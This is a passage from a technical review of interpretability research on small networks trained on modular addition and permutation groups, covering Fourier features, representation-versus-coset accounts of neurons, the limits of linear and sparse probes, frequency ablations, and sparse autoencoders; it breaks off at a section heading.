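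A larger gap matters because real networks compute the waves imprecisely. The squared distance between two residue vectors is twice the gap in their scores. The nearest residues are 0.056 apart on one circle of radius 1 and 2.2 apart on five circles. The five-circle vectors are only 2.2 times as long but tolerate about 40 times as much random error. The angle between the closest pair increases from 3 degrees to 59 degrees, whereas 113 random directions in ten dimensions usually include a pair less than 30 degrees apart.

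Rangamani's recurrent network shows what happens without this protection. Removing any one of its six frequencies left accuracy at 99.4 per cent or higher. When Rangamani removed them cumulatively, accuracy was 87.3 per cent with three frequencies left, 28.3 per cent with two and 6.2 per cent with one. With exact cosines, the right answer would still have the highest score in every case. The errors must therefore come from imprecision that was large enough to change the highest-scoring answer once the gaps between scores had shrunk.

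### Which list describes the network better

Both lists fit the embedding exactly, so choosing between them requires evidence beyond the vectors themselves.

The order of the residues around the circle supports the wave explanation over packing. Five points can be arranged around a circle in 12 different orders, if we ignore rotations and reflections. All 12 give the same set of overlaps, so no order would be better than another for a network that only had to store five equally important, equally frequent residues. Only two of them, the orders for frequencies 1 and 2, turn addition into rotation. For p = 113, only 56 of the 112!/2 possible orders do. Packing can explain why residues share a plane but not why they appear in one of these orders. The data don't supply the order either, since all pairs of residues are equally frequent.

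A random packing would also be much less useful for computing. Ding and colleagues froze a random embedding and trained only the MLP. The test loss fell sharply once the embedding had more than about 59 dimensions, one for each residue. Beyond that point the residue vectors are linearly independent, so a linear map can extract every wave exactly. With fewer dimensions, the best linear map recovers on average only d/p of a wave's variance, where d is the number of dimensions and p the number of residues. For 16 dimensions, that is 27 per cent. A trained embedding allows exact extraction of the waves it uses in far fewer dimensions because it arranges the residues to fit those waves.

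The list of waves is also shorter, since within the ten dimensions it has only five frequencies with their strengths and phases, whereas the list of residues has 113 positions, or 1,130 numbers. We can also use the waves to predict the position of a residue that we have not looked at.

Prieto and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in another network, which learned the relative positions of 1,000 US cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. They fitted a linear probe to the coordinates of some cities and used it to locate the others, with an average R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent when they kept only the directions that carry the coordinates, and to 22 per cent when they removed those directions. Two coordinates describe nearly everything the network uses, whereas 1,000 separate city features would have to be heavily packed.

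Prieto and colleagues treat modular addition as the same kind of case and conclude that its circles involve no superposition. But the two networks differ at the output. The map network's output is one of eight compass directions, which does not require identifying a city, whereas the adding network must identify one residue among 113. Its final matrix converts ten waves into a score for every residue, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the p = 113 transformer, the loss on unseen pairs is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the right answer receives almost all of the probability. The network therefore contains a non-linear decoder that recovers the packed answers almost perfectly.

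The better list of features can thus depend on the layer. Waves explain the embedding and the MLP, where the network has to turn addition into rotation. At the output, the network has to distinguish the residues, and the overlap between them determines how reliably it can do so. Methods that look for features without knowing the task need some other basis for choosing between waves and residues. A method that favours few active features, such as a sparse autoencoder, would favour one active residue over ten active waves.

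## Concepts other than frequencies: groups, cosets and mixed operations

Waves suit modular addition unusually well, so single-frequency neurons might be specific to that task. Researchers have tested this by training similar networks on other operations, most often on combining permutations. These networks also contain neurons that fit a single concept, but researchers disagree about what the concept is.

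### Groups and their representations

A *group* is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into another element of the set. One element, the identity, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The residues modulo p form a group under addition. The permutations of n objects also form a group, called S_n, in which ab means "do b, then a". The order usually matters in S_n, unlike in addition. S₃ has 6 elements and S₅ has 120.

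A *representation* assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. S₃ is the group of permutations of three objects. If three cards lie at corners 1, 2 and 3 of an equilateral triangle, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, each permutation of the cards is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which can be written as a 2×2 matrix. No line through the centre stays in place under all six matrices, so this representation is *irreducible*, meaning that it doesn't split into smaller ones. S₃ has two other irreducible representations. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every permutation, and the sign representation assigns 1 to permutations made by an even number of swaps and −1 to those made by an odd number.

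Frequencies are the irreducible representations of modular addition. Frequency k maps residue a to a rotation by 2πka/p, and adding two residues composes their rotations. Any function of the residues is a sum of waves, and similarly, any function on a finite group is a weighted sum of matrix entries from its irreducible representations. An irreducible representation of S_n with d×d matrices contributes d² entries, so S₃ has 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The irreducible representations of S₅ have matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, which gives 120 entries.

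### One representation per neuron

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* extends the single-frequency result to every finite group. Its theorem covers a two-layer network with quadratic activation and separate weights for the left and right inputs, trained on the full composition table. With probability one over the random initial weights, each neuron ends up with a single non-trivial irreducible representation (plus its complex conjugate, if that is different).

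The theorem has strict conditions. Training changes only the directions of the weight vectors, and a small fixed scale keeps the network's outputs close to uniform guessing. The proof also replaces the cross-entropy loss with a simpler approximation. The theorem describes where unlimited training on this simpler loss ends, but the two losses are guaranteed to lead to similar weights only for a limited time.

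The theorem also restricts how a neuron uses its representation. For representations with real matrices, the neuron's weight for element g takes the form

f(g) = u · ρ(g)v

where ρ(g) is the matrix for g and u and v are fixed vectors. The matrix moves v, and the weight measures the result along u. The neuron therefore carries one particular combination of the d² matrix entries. Experiments on a group of 21 elements, some of whose representations have 3×3 matrices, showed the predicted pattern.

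Which representation a neuron learns depends on the training setup. Random weights have more of their squared length in larger representations. For S₅, the average is 30 per cent in the 6×6 representation and 0.8 per cent in the sign. In quadratic networks trained on S₄, this initial share seems to determine which representation a neuron learns, since larger representations were learned more often. By contrast, the 50 ReLU networks trained on S₅ with weight decay in *A Toy Model of Universality* most often learned the sign and the *standard* representation, the four-dimensional counterpart of the triangle, and never learned the 6×6 one.

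### Representations or cosets

*A Toy Model of Universality* proposes that these networks multiply matrices. The embeddings supply the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), the neurons compute their product ρ(ab), and the score of candidate c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹). The trace is largest when abc⁻¹ is the identity, that is, when c is the right answer. For modular addition the trace equals 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

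The evidence comes mainly from one network with 128 neurons, trained on S₅. Its embeddings used only 17 of the 120 possible dimensions, 16 for the entries of the standard representation and one for the sign. The standard representation alone was carried by 119 neurons and the sign alone by seven, while two neurons were always off. Matrix entries for a, b and ab explained 88 per cent of the variance of the standard neurons. The part for ab made up only 11 per cent, about the same as the share of the a + b wave in an ideal simple neuron. Removing it raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than uniform guessing. Replacing the neurons with the exact entries of ρ(ab) reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

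Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and concluded instead that its concepts are *cosets*. A subgroup is a subset that forms a group by itself, such as the permutations that leave the card in place 5 where it is. Combining every element of a subgroup with one fixed element of the group gives a coset. For this subgroup, each coset contains all the permutations that move the card in place 5 to one particular place.

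Their example is a neuron that helps determine whether ab moves the card in place 5 to place 1. Permutation b first moves that card to some place j, and a must then move it from j to 1. The neuron's weights depend only on j:

| j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left weight if a moves place j to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right weight if b moves place 5 to place j | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

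If the two values of j match, the weights cancel and the neuron outputs zero. Otherwise the sum is positive or negative. ReLU passes only the positive sums, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed for the negative ones. If either neuron is active, the card does not end up in place 1, and the output weights reduce the scores of the permutations that would put it there. The 25 combinations of starting and final place are enough to identify every permutation.

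To measure how well a neuron fits this description, Stander and colleagues summed the variance of its pre-activation within each coset and divided by the total variance. The result is zero if the neuron has one value per coset. They searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ and all 1,455 of S₆ for the best fit. In 228 networks, over 99.2 per cent of neurons scored below 1, and most of those scored below 0.000001. Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

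Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign. They explain the match between scores and traces as a by-product of counting how many cosets ab and c share. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4 per cent. The average was −0.2 per cent for neurons whose subgroups were only related versions of each other, such as "leaves place 1 alone" and "leaves place 2 alone", although such neurons often carry the same representation.

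The comparison of output weights shows that the representation is too coarse a label to distinguish neurons, since 119 neurons in one network share the label "standard". The label could still be correct, because two neurons can use different vectors u and v within the same representation, and their output weights would then differ too.

### A neuron that fits both descriptions

The triangle shows how both accounts can be right about a single neuron. Let v point to corner 3 and u point in the direction of 30 degrees. The weight f(g) = u · ρ(g)v then depends only on where g moves the card in place 3. The weight is 0.87 if the card moves to place 1, 0 if it moves to place 2 and −0.87 if it stays in place 3. The neuron uses a single irreducible representation, and its weight is also constant on each coset.

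Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found this structure in trained networks. The vectors v come from a small set whose members the representation only permutes, as it does the corners of the triangle. Wu and colleagues call this a ρ-set and prove that a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when the weights use one irreducible representation and are constant on the cosets of some non-trivial subgroup.

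Neither property is sufficient by itself. The trace of the triangle's matrices uses one representation, but it is 2 for the identity and smaller for every other permutation, so it isn't constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element. Conversely, consider a weight that is 1 if the card in place 3 stays there and 0 otherwise. This weight is constant on cosets, but it equals

1/3 + (2/3) v · ρ(g)v

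and so combines the trivial representation with the 2×2 one. The theorem for quadratic networks guarantees one representation but doesn't require v to be a corner. For most other choices of v, f takes six different values on S₃, and the coset description fails.

The ρ-set also explains a puzzling result in *A Toy Model of Universality*. S₅ has two faithful representations with 4×4 matrices (faithful means that different permutations get different matrices), yet networks learn the standard one much more often. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so it needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

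The choice between representations and cosets also affects whether the network uses superposition. Suppose that an embedding stores the 16 entries of the standard matrix on perpendicular directions. If the features are matrix entries, nothing overlaps. If they are the 25 facts of the form "the card in place j moves to place i", their directions overlap and outnumber the dimensions. A linear decoder can nevertheless read each fact exactly, as

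1/5 + (4/5) v_i · ρ(g)v_j

where v₁ to v₅ are the corners of the four-dimensional counterpart of the triangle. This is possible because the facts don't vary freely: every permutation makes exactly five of them true, one for each card. The 25 facts are therefore in linear superposition. With the 120 permutations themselves as features, a linear decoder would reach an R² of only 16/119, or 0.13. All three lists describe the same 16 numbers.

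### Which tests separate the accounts

Stander and colleagues supported their account with interventions on 128 networks. For example, they predicted that reversing the sign of one embedding would ruin the cancellation and that reversing both would not. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on 128 networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the whole group and the identity alone, so the networks can't be using cosets. The results nevertheless went in the same direction:

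| Intervention | Accuracy on S₅ (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

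Stander and colleagues considered the absolute-value result particularly hard to explain without cosets, because the loss fell as well. But replacing ReLU with the absolute value also lowered the loss in the networks that add modulo 53. As in the modular networks discussed earlier, only the |x| half of ReLU contributes to the answer, so the replacement doubles the useful signal. These interventions do not support the coset account over its rivals, because the rival accounts predict the same results.

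Wu and colleagues used a stricter test, which turns an explanation into a proof about the network's accuracy. A program builds an idealized network from the explanation and calculates the margin between the right answer's score and the next highest. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. The real network is certain to be correct on any input pair whose margin exceeds that bound. A vague explanation leaves many weights unspecified, so the program has to assume the worst case for them.

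For 100 networks trained on S₅, the coset explanation gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0 per cent every time. The ρ-set explanation gave a minimum of 50.4 per cent on average, and the computation took about a third of the time needed to check every pair of inputs. The minimum was near 100 per cent for roughly half of the networks and 0 for the others. Many of the failures had identifiable causes. In some networks the vector u differed between neurons that should have shared it, and in others some required pairs of vectors were missing.

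Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of 0 per cent doesn't refute the coset account, because their program may have produced a lower guarantee than necessary. The failures of their own account are more informative about the one-concept hypothesis. In every network they examined, including those they couldn't explain, each neuron used one representation and was constant on cosets. Every neuron can therefore have a clear label even when the algorithm that combines them is unknown.

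In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) intervened on the whole embedding instead, confining it in S₅ networks to the 16 dimensions of one faithful 4×4 representation. The median number of steps before the network generalized fell from 64,050 to 150. They also tried representations that give several elements the same matrix, which limits accuracy because the network can't distinguish those elements. With only the sign, for example, 60 permutations share each value, so accuracy can't exceed 1/60. Trained networks stopped at the ceilings they had calculated in advance.

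These results are good evidence that the embedding must contain a complete faithful representation. But they cannot distinguish matrix entries from cosets, because the 25 facts about cards span the same 16 dimensions as the matrix entries, apart from a constant.

### Approximate cosets in modular addition

Exact cosets cannot explain addition modulo a prime, but McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate ones. With the composite modulus 15, a wave of frequency 5 repeats every 3 residues, so it is constant on each coset of the multiples of 3. With the prime modulus 113, a cosine of frequency 14 has nearly the same value at residues 0, 8, 16 and 24, so these residues behave almost like members of one coset. The value drifts as more steps of 8 are taken, and it is close to zero after 28 steps.

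The proposed algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which, for example, a number's remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5 together determine its remainder modulo 15. The neurons of each frequency select approximate cosets that contain the answer, and combining several frequencies leaves only the correct answer. McCracken and colleagues found that this description fits all the architectures they tested, including clock and pizza networks.

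However, any individual neuron that passes a test for a single frequency will also fit an approximate coset, because the approximate coset follows directly from the wave. The fit therefore isn't independent evidence that the neuron tracks cosets. The proposal is more informative about how the frequencies work together, including how many a network needs.

### Other arithmetic operations

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Grokked Transformers in Complex Modular Arithmetic*, trained one-layer transformers (p = 97) on addition, subtraction, multiplication and polynomials. The embeddings for addition and subtraction had a few strong frequencies, while those for multiplication used all frequencies about equally, with cosines stronger than sines. But the discrete-log clock shows that such an even spread may mean only that the usual frequencies are the wrong concepts to look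 for.

To compare operations, Furuta and colleagues also copied parts of a trained network into a new one and froze them. Frozen embeddings from addition sped up learning of subtraction, and vice versa. Multiplication embeddings hindered learning of both, and embeddings from either one hindered learning of multiplication. This supports the view that addition and subtraction share a representation that multiplication doesn't use.

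The same test gave a less clear result for the rest of the transformer. Frozen layers from a subtraction network didn't help a new network learn addition or multiplication, but they didn't help it learn subtraction either. The failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence that the algorithms differ.

In networks that learned polynomials, Furuta and colleagues often found a "superposition" of the patterns from elementary operations. The network for ab + b, for example, showed both addition and multiplication patterns. The researchers use "superposition" to mean a combination of patterns, not storage along overlapping directions. Their measurements sum each frequency's strength over a whole layer, so they don't show whether any single neuron or direction mixes the patterns.

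Networks easily learned sums of powers and higher-degree polynomials that factor into simple expressions such as (a + b)⁴. They failed to generalize on many polynomials with higher-degree cross terms, and no clear pattern emerged in those cases. These failed networks are therefore not examples of a working algorithm built from mixed concepts. They may simply have memorized their training pairs.

### Several operations in one network

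A network that learns several operations has more to store, which makes shared directions more likely. In Furuta and colleagues' experiments, 30 per cent of pairs was enough for a transformer to learn addition, subtraction or multiplication alone. One transformer could also learn all three together, but it needed more pairs.

Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani (*Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, ICML 2026) found that networks trained on addition and subtraction used the same frequencies for both operations in their embeddings. Networks trained on addition and multiplication mixed the frequencies for the two operations in the same embedding dimensions, which made it harder to intervene on one operation without affecting the other.

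Sharing dimensions doesn't establish superposition, because two sets of waves can share every coordinate while lying in perpendicular planes. The embedding also probably has enough room for both operations, since networks trained on one operation typically use about ten dimensions. Dalal and colleagues separated the frequencies by adding a penalty that favours few frequencies within each group of dimensions, which suggests that the network didn't have to mix them. The rank of the combined embedding, or the angles between the planes for the two operations, would show whether the directions overlap.

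Superposition becomes more plausible in later layers. The embedding of a residue is the same for every operation, so all its waves are always active. After attention has read the operation symbol, the waves in a + b are useful only for addition problems. If n operations are equally common and each one's waves are zero on problems with other operations, the kurtosis of a wave rises from 1.5 to 1.5n. It reaches the threshold of 3 with two operations and exceeds it with three. The threshold is only a rough guide here too, but superposition may be worth looking for in the MLPs of networks that learn many operations.

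## What probes and ablations establish

The concepts a network represents might be waves, cosets or matrix entries. The most common way to test for them is a *linear probe*, a small model trained to predict a property from the network's activations. An *ablation* instead removes part of the activations or the output and measures how much worse the network performs.

### Probing for a wave

Take the cosine of frequency k in the p = 113 transformer. The probe's inputs are the 113 embedding vectors h(0) to h(112), each with 128 numbers, and its prediction for residue a is

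v · h(a) + c

Least squares finds the 128 weights in v and the constant c that bring the predictions as close as possible to cos(2πka/p). A second probe does the same for the sine, and R² measures how well each probe fits. If both reach R² = 1, their predictions put every residue in its correct position on the circle.

A probe can score perfectly on a network that has learned nothing. To do so, it must satisfy 113 equations, one for each residue, and it has 128 weights. Before training, the residues' vectors are random, and 113 random vectors in 128 dimensions are almost always linearly independent, so the equations have an exact solution whatever the targets are. It follows from linear algebra, without any experiment, that a probe fitted on all residues before training scores 1 for the waves of all 56 frequencies, for "a is even", and for a list of 113 coin flips.

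A somewhat narrower embedding hardly helps, since by the same reasoning 100 random dimensions give an average R² of 0.89. Training doesn't remove the problem either. Weight decay shrinks the unused directions of the embedding, but a probe with large enough weights can amplify them unless they reach exactly zero.

### Controls

The simplest remedy is to fit the probe on some residues and test it on the others. In a random embedding, the vector of a held-out residue is unrelated to the vectors used to fit the probe, so the expected R² on held-out residues is zero or below. If the embedding consists of six exact circles, a probe fitted on any 13 residues predicts the other 100 without error. Prieto and colleagues used this kind of control when they tested their probe on unseen cities.

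Researchers can also run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network to see how much of the score comes from the architecture and the inputs. Probes can read a surprising amount of information from random networks. Shi and colleagues review a 2024 proof by Hänni and colleagues that a linear map can read the AND of any two on/off inputs from a suitable random one-layer MLP. They also describe a randomly initialized transformer for chess transcripts on which probes scored 0.89 for castling rights, because castling rights correlate with the move number and the syntax of the transcript.

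Another check is the share of the activations' variance that the wave accounts for. In a random embedding, each of the 112 waves accounts for about 0.9 per cent. In an embedding made of six equally strong circles, each of their waves accounts for 8.3 per cent.

A probe may pass all these checks and still find something the network doesn't use. For example, the embedding of the p = 113 transformer has a sixth strong frequency that later layers barely use. A probe for it should do well on held-out residues, find a wave with a sizeable share of the variance, and fail on held-out residues in the untrained network.

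A probe on a later layer is less likely to fit a function by accident. The MLP has 512 neurons, but there are 12,769 input pairs, so a probe can explain only about 4 per cent of the variance of a random function of the pair. If swapping a and b changes neither the network's activations nor the function's value, there are only 6,441 distinct inputs and the figure is 8 per cent.

Even with a large number of pairs, a probe can still give a false positive. If attention averages the two embeddings, a linear probe can read f(a) + f(b) exactly for any function f of a single residue, even in an untrained network. Holding out pairs doesn't expose this, because each residue in a held-out pair also occurs in other pairs. The probe has to be tested on residues that appear in none of the pairs it was fitted on. A wave in a + b is uncorrelated with every function of the form f(a) + g(b), so a linear probe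 on the averaged embeddings gets an R² of 0 for it. A high score after the MLP therefore means that the network has combined the two inputs nonlinearly.

The final matrix provides an even better test for the waves in a + b, because it shows which directions the network reads, so nobody has to fit one. Nanda and colleagues took these directions from four further networks, trained from other random starting points, and found that a single wave in a + b explained between 92.7 and 99.3 per cent of the variance along each direction. Rangamani ran a similar test on a recurrent network, where a cosine and a sine in a + b fitted the readings with relative errors between 0.3 and 1.7 per cent.

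### When a linear probe misses a feature

A linear probe can also fail to detect a feature that the network stores well, as it does when two rare features point in opposite directions. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that a low linear probe score does not show that a feature is absent.

The same thing happens with residues. With five equally strong circles, a linear probe for "the input is 17" has an R² of only 0.09. But the reading along residue 17's direction is 5 for residue 17 and at most 2.59 for any other, so a threshold of 4 identifies it without error. The probe's direction was good enough, and its R² was low because the target was exactly 1 for residue 17 and exactly 0 for the rest.

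A more flexible decoder avoids this error but makes false positives more likely. Since cos 2t = 2cos² t − 1, a decoder that can square its inputs recovers frequency 28 perfectly from an embedding that contains only frequency 14. A linear probe scores 0 on the same task. Given the embeddings of a and b side by side, a flexible enough decoder can compute a + b before the network has added them. Interpreting a probe result therefore requires knowing the class of decoder that produced it.

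### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Required evidence | Example in modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder does better than a guess that ignores the activations | Any probe that beats guessing on held-out residues |
| Accessibility | A decoder of a stated class reaches R² ≥ 1 − ε | A linear probe for a cosine and a sine |
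| Identification | Samples of the activations determine the feature's direction, up to order, sign and scale | A sparse dictionary, if its assumptions hold |
| Functional substitution | The network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activations | Keeping only the ten directions of the key frequencies |
| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Removing a key frequency |
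| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts results that it was not fitted to | Replacing ReLU with the absolute value |

A claim at one level of the table doesn't always imply the claims above it. A probe can read a wave accurately without identifying its direction. If the directions of two waves are 60 degrees apart, the probe for one has to be perpendicular to the direction of the other, which puts it 30 degrees away from the direction of its own wave. For a circle, the directions of the cosine and the sine can't be identified separately without labels. Rotating the axes gives another pair of waves that describes the same points equally well, so the activations alone can determine the plane but not its axes.

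Other methods are meant to reach the higher levels. Replacement networks, which imitate a layer with a sparser one, are meant to establish functional substitution. Parameter decomposition, which splits the trained weights into components, is meant to establish mechanistic faithfulness. Using these methods doesn't guarantee that a result reaches the intended level. A successful prediction, the last row of the table, supports an account only if rival accounts predict something else. The absolute-value test failed that condition as evidence for cosets.

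### How many neurons carry a feature

An ordinary probe can put weight on every neuron, so it doesn't show whether a feature sits in one neuron or in hundreds. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues addressed this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) with *sparse probing*, which limits the probe to at most q neurons. A high score at q = 1 means a single neuron is enough to detect the feature, while a score that rises only as q grows means the feature is spread over several.

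Finding the best q neurons is hard because there are so many possible subsets. Gurnee and colleagues first discarded neurons whose average activation differed little between texts with and without the feature. For small q, they then used an optimization procedure to find a provably best subset of the remaining neurons. For larger q, they retrained the probe repeatedly, dropping the neurons with the smallest weights each time. They measured the probe's performance on held-out text with the F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most occurrences of the feature with few false alarms.

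A neuron that fires on nearly every French passage but also on much else may be polysemantic, or it may track something broader than French. A neuron that fires almost only on French passages but misses many of them may track something narrower, such as French nouns. A probe's accuracy also depends on the examples in its dataset. If a dataset for "politician" contains only politicians' names and random words, the probe can succeed by detecting people in general.

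Gurnee and colleagues tested over 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many features needed combinations of neurons, each of which also responded to unrelated phrases. Shi and colleagues note that the sum of three such neurons separated one compound word almost perfectly from the other word combinations observed. Middle layers contained neurons that seemed dedicated to a single context, such as French text or Python code. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, though individual features varied.

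These results suggest superposition in early layers but do not establish its strong form. Gurnee and colleagues did not try to find more features than neurons, and they thought their method could not firmly show that a neuron tracks only one feature. A neuron can also detect a feature without having much effect on the model's loss. Ablating one French neuron raised the loss by 8 per cent in the smallest model, but the corresponding increase in the largest was 0.2 per cent.

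Later researchers used sparse probing to score sparse autoencoders, probing dictionary latents instead of neurons. Shi and colleagues report mixed results from audits of that score. On artificial data, dictionaries reached over 99 per cent accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On a language model, a dictionary with constrained or partly random weights scored 0.69 with one latent, compared with 0.72 for a fully trained one. Makelov and colleagues (2025) added causal tests, which probing lacks. They built a dictionary from the average activations for known properties of a sentence, then tested whether its reconstruction preserved the model's behaviour and whether removing that reconstruction destroyed the behaviour.

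Modular addition shows another limit of the method. Consider ideal simple neurons, which have two equal waves and no bias, and try to read cos(w(a+b)) from them. A calculation for the best-placed phases gives:

| Neurons in the probe | Phases | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0°, 180° | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 0.80 |
| Very many | evenly spread | 0.81 |

Sparse probing finds the smallest group of neurons from which a feature can be read, which may be far smaller than the group the network uses. Probing four neurons works almost as well as probing any larger number, although a trained cluster contains about a hundred. The ceiling of 0.81 comes from the pizza factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, and trained networks exceed it because their neurons deviate from the ideal.

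### Removing and keeping frequencies

Nanda and colleagues tested which frequencies the p = 113 transformer uses by taking the Fourier transform of its logits over all 12,769 input pairs, setting some of the terms to zero and recomputing the loss. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the removed terms were slightly harmful noise.

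Four more networks with the same design gave similar results:

| Network | Loss when intact | Key frequencies removed | Only key frequencies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Ablating the key frequencies shows that the network needs them, and ablating all the other frequencies shows that the key ones are sufficient.

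A large loss after an ablation doesn't measure how much information the removed part carried. A network that gave all 113 candidates the same score would have a loss of ln 113, or 4.73. Lost information alone can't push the loss above that value, so when an ablated network's loss is higher, its remaining logits must favour wrong answers. For example, when Nanda and colleagues set the output of all attention heads to zero, the loss rose to 24.3.

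### Restricted and excluded loss during training

Nanda and colleagues also tracked the effects of both ablations throughout training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when the logits keep only the constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. They reasoned that memorized answers would be spread over the whole Fourier spectrum, so deleting five frequencies would hardly affect them.

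During the first 1,400 passes through the data, training loss and excluded loss fell together, while test loss and restricted loss stayed high. The network was memorizing without the key frequencies it would later use. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, training and test loss barely changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network still answered its training pairs correctly, but it increasingly used the key frequencies to do so. Test loss dropped suddenly between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as weight decay removed the memorized answers.

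For about 8,000 passes, then, the network's ordinary losses did not show that its method was changing. The same weights contained two mechanisms, which the ablations could distinguish because one used a few frequencies and the other used all of them. A drawback of restricted loss is that the key frequencies are known only after training. Nanda and colleagues suggest computing excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value, which gave broadly similar curves without that knowledge.

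### Redundant but not idle

Removing one frequency clearly raised the p = 113 transformer's loss, while removing any one of the six frequencies in Rangamani's recurrent network barely reduced its accuracy. These results are compatible because loss can rise sharply without changing which answer scores highest. Under the cosine formula with equal weights, removing frequency 52 from the transformer shrinks the gap between the right answer's score and its closest rival's to about a third of its original size. If the closest rivals alone determined the loss, it would rise more than ten-thousandfold, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to roughly 0.01, but the right answer would still have the highest score on every pair.

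The frequencies are therefore redundant for choosing the right answer, though each adds to the margin. The recurrent network's accuracy stayed at 100 per cent without frequencies 47 and 29, and began to fall only when a third was removed. But Rangamani removed the frequencies cumulatively in only one order. With the six single removals, that order covers 11 of the 63 possible combinations, and removing a different set of three might do more or less damage.

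A short list of strong "key" frequencies can leave out components that the network uses. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) repeated the tests on modular subtraction and found several "dependent" frequencies, which do not count as key but whose removal makes the loss worse. The criterion was lenient, since an increase in loss of one billionth was enough, but keeping only the key frequencies also made the loss significantly worse. In modular addition, by contrast, the non-key frequencies had a negligible effect.

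### Whether one frequency can go without disturbing another

Ablations on the logits cannot show that a network represents different frequencies in separate internal directions. Waves of different frequencies are orthogonal as functions of the input, so deleting one from the logits leaves the others intact even if their directions inside the network overlap heavily.

A fairer test is to remove directions from a layer. In the recurrent network, this worked cleanly only at the output matrix. When Rangamani removed all components linked to one frequency from an earlier layer, that frequency disappeared throughout the network, but others weakened and accuracy fell. Either the frequencies' planes overlap, or the decomposition mixed frequencies of nearly equal strength.

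Two ablations of the same embedding could distinguish between these explanations. Subtracting a wave from the list of residue vectors removes only that wave, whatever the angles between the waves' directions. Projecting out the wave's direction also removes part of any other wave that overlaps with it. The other wave loses 3 per cent of its variance if the two directions are 80 degrees apart and 25 per cent if they are 60 degrees apart. The difference between the two ablations would therefore measure the overlap.

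## What sparse dictionaries find in circular representations

A sparse autoencoder learns recurring directions from a network's activations, and researchers then work out what each direction represents. Unlike probes and ablations, it doesn't require researchers to name the properties they are looking for in advance. This could help with modular addition, where researchers disagree about which concepts to look for. However, the training objective favours features that each lie along a single direction, and a circle spans two dimensions.

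### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x with n numbers, converts it into a longer list of m numbers, and rebuilds x from that list. The encoder computes the list,

z = ReLU(W x + b)

and the decoder turns it back into a vector:

x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + z_m d_m + c

Each entry of the list is a latent, with an activation z_i that depends on the input and a direction d_i that does not. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimize the average of

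|x − x′|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + ... + z_m)

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss. The sum of the activations is the L1 penalty, which pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so the directions need a fixed length, usually 1.

Some variants limit the number of active latents instead of penalizing their sum. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest activations on each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

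*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) traces the design of sparse autoencoders to the superposition hypothesis. The dictionary therefore has many more features than the layer has dimensions, typically 16 to 64 times as many. The design assumes that each feature is a single direction with a strength of zero or more, and that most features are off on any given input. A circle in a network trained on modular arithmetic breaks both assumptions, because it needs two dimensions, with a cosine and a sine that can each be negative, and it is active for every residue.

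### A lookup table costs less than the circles

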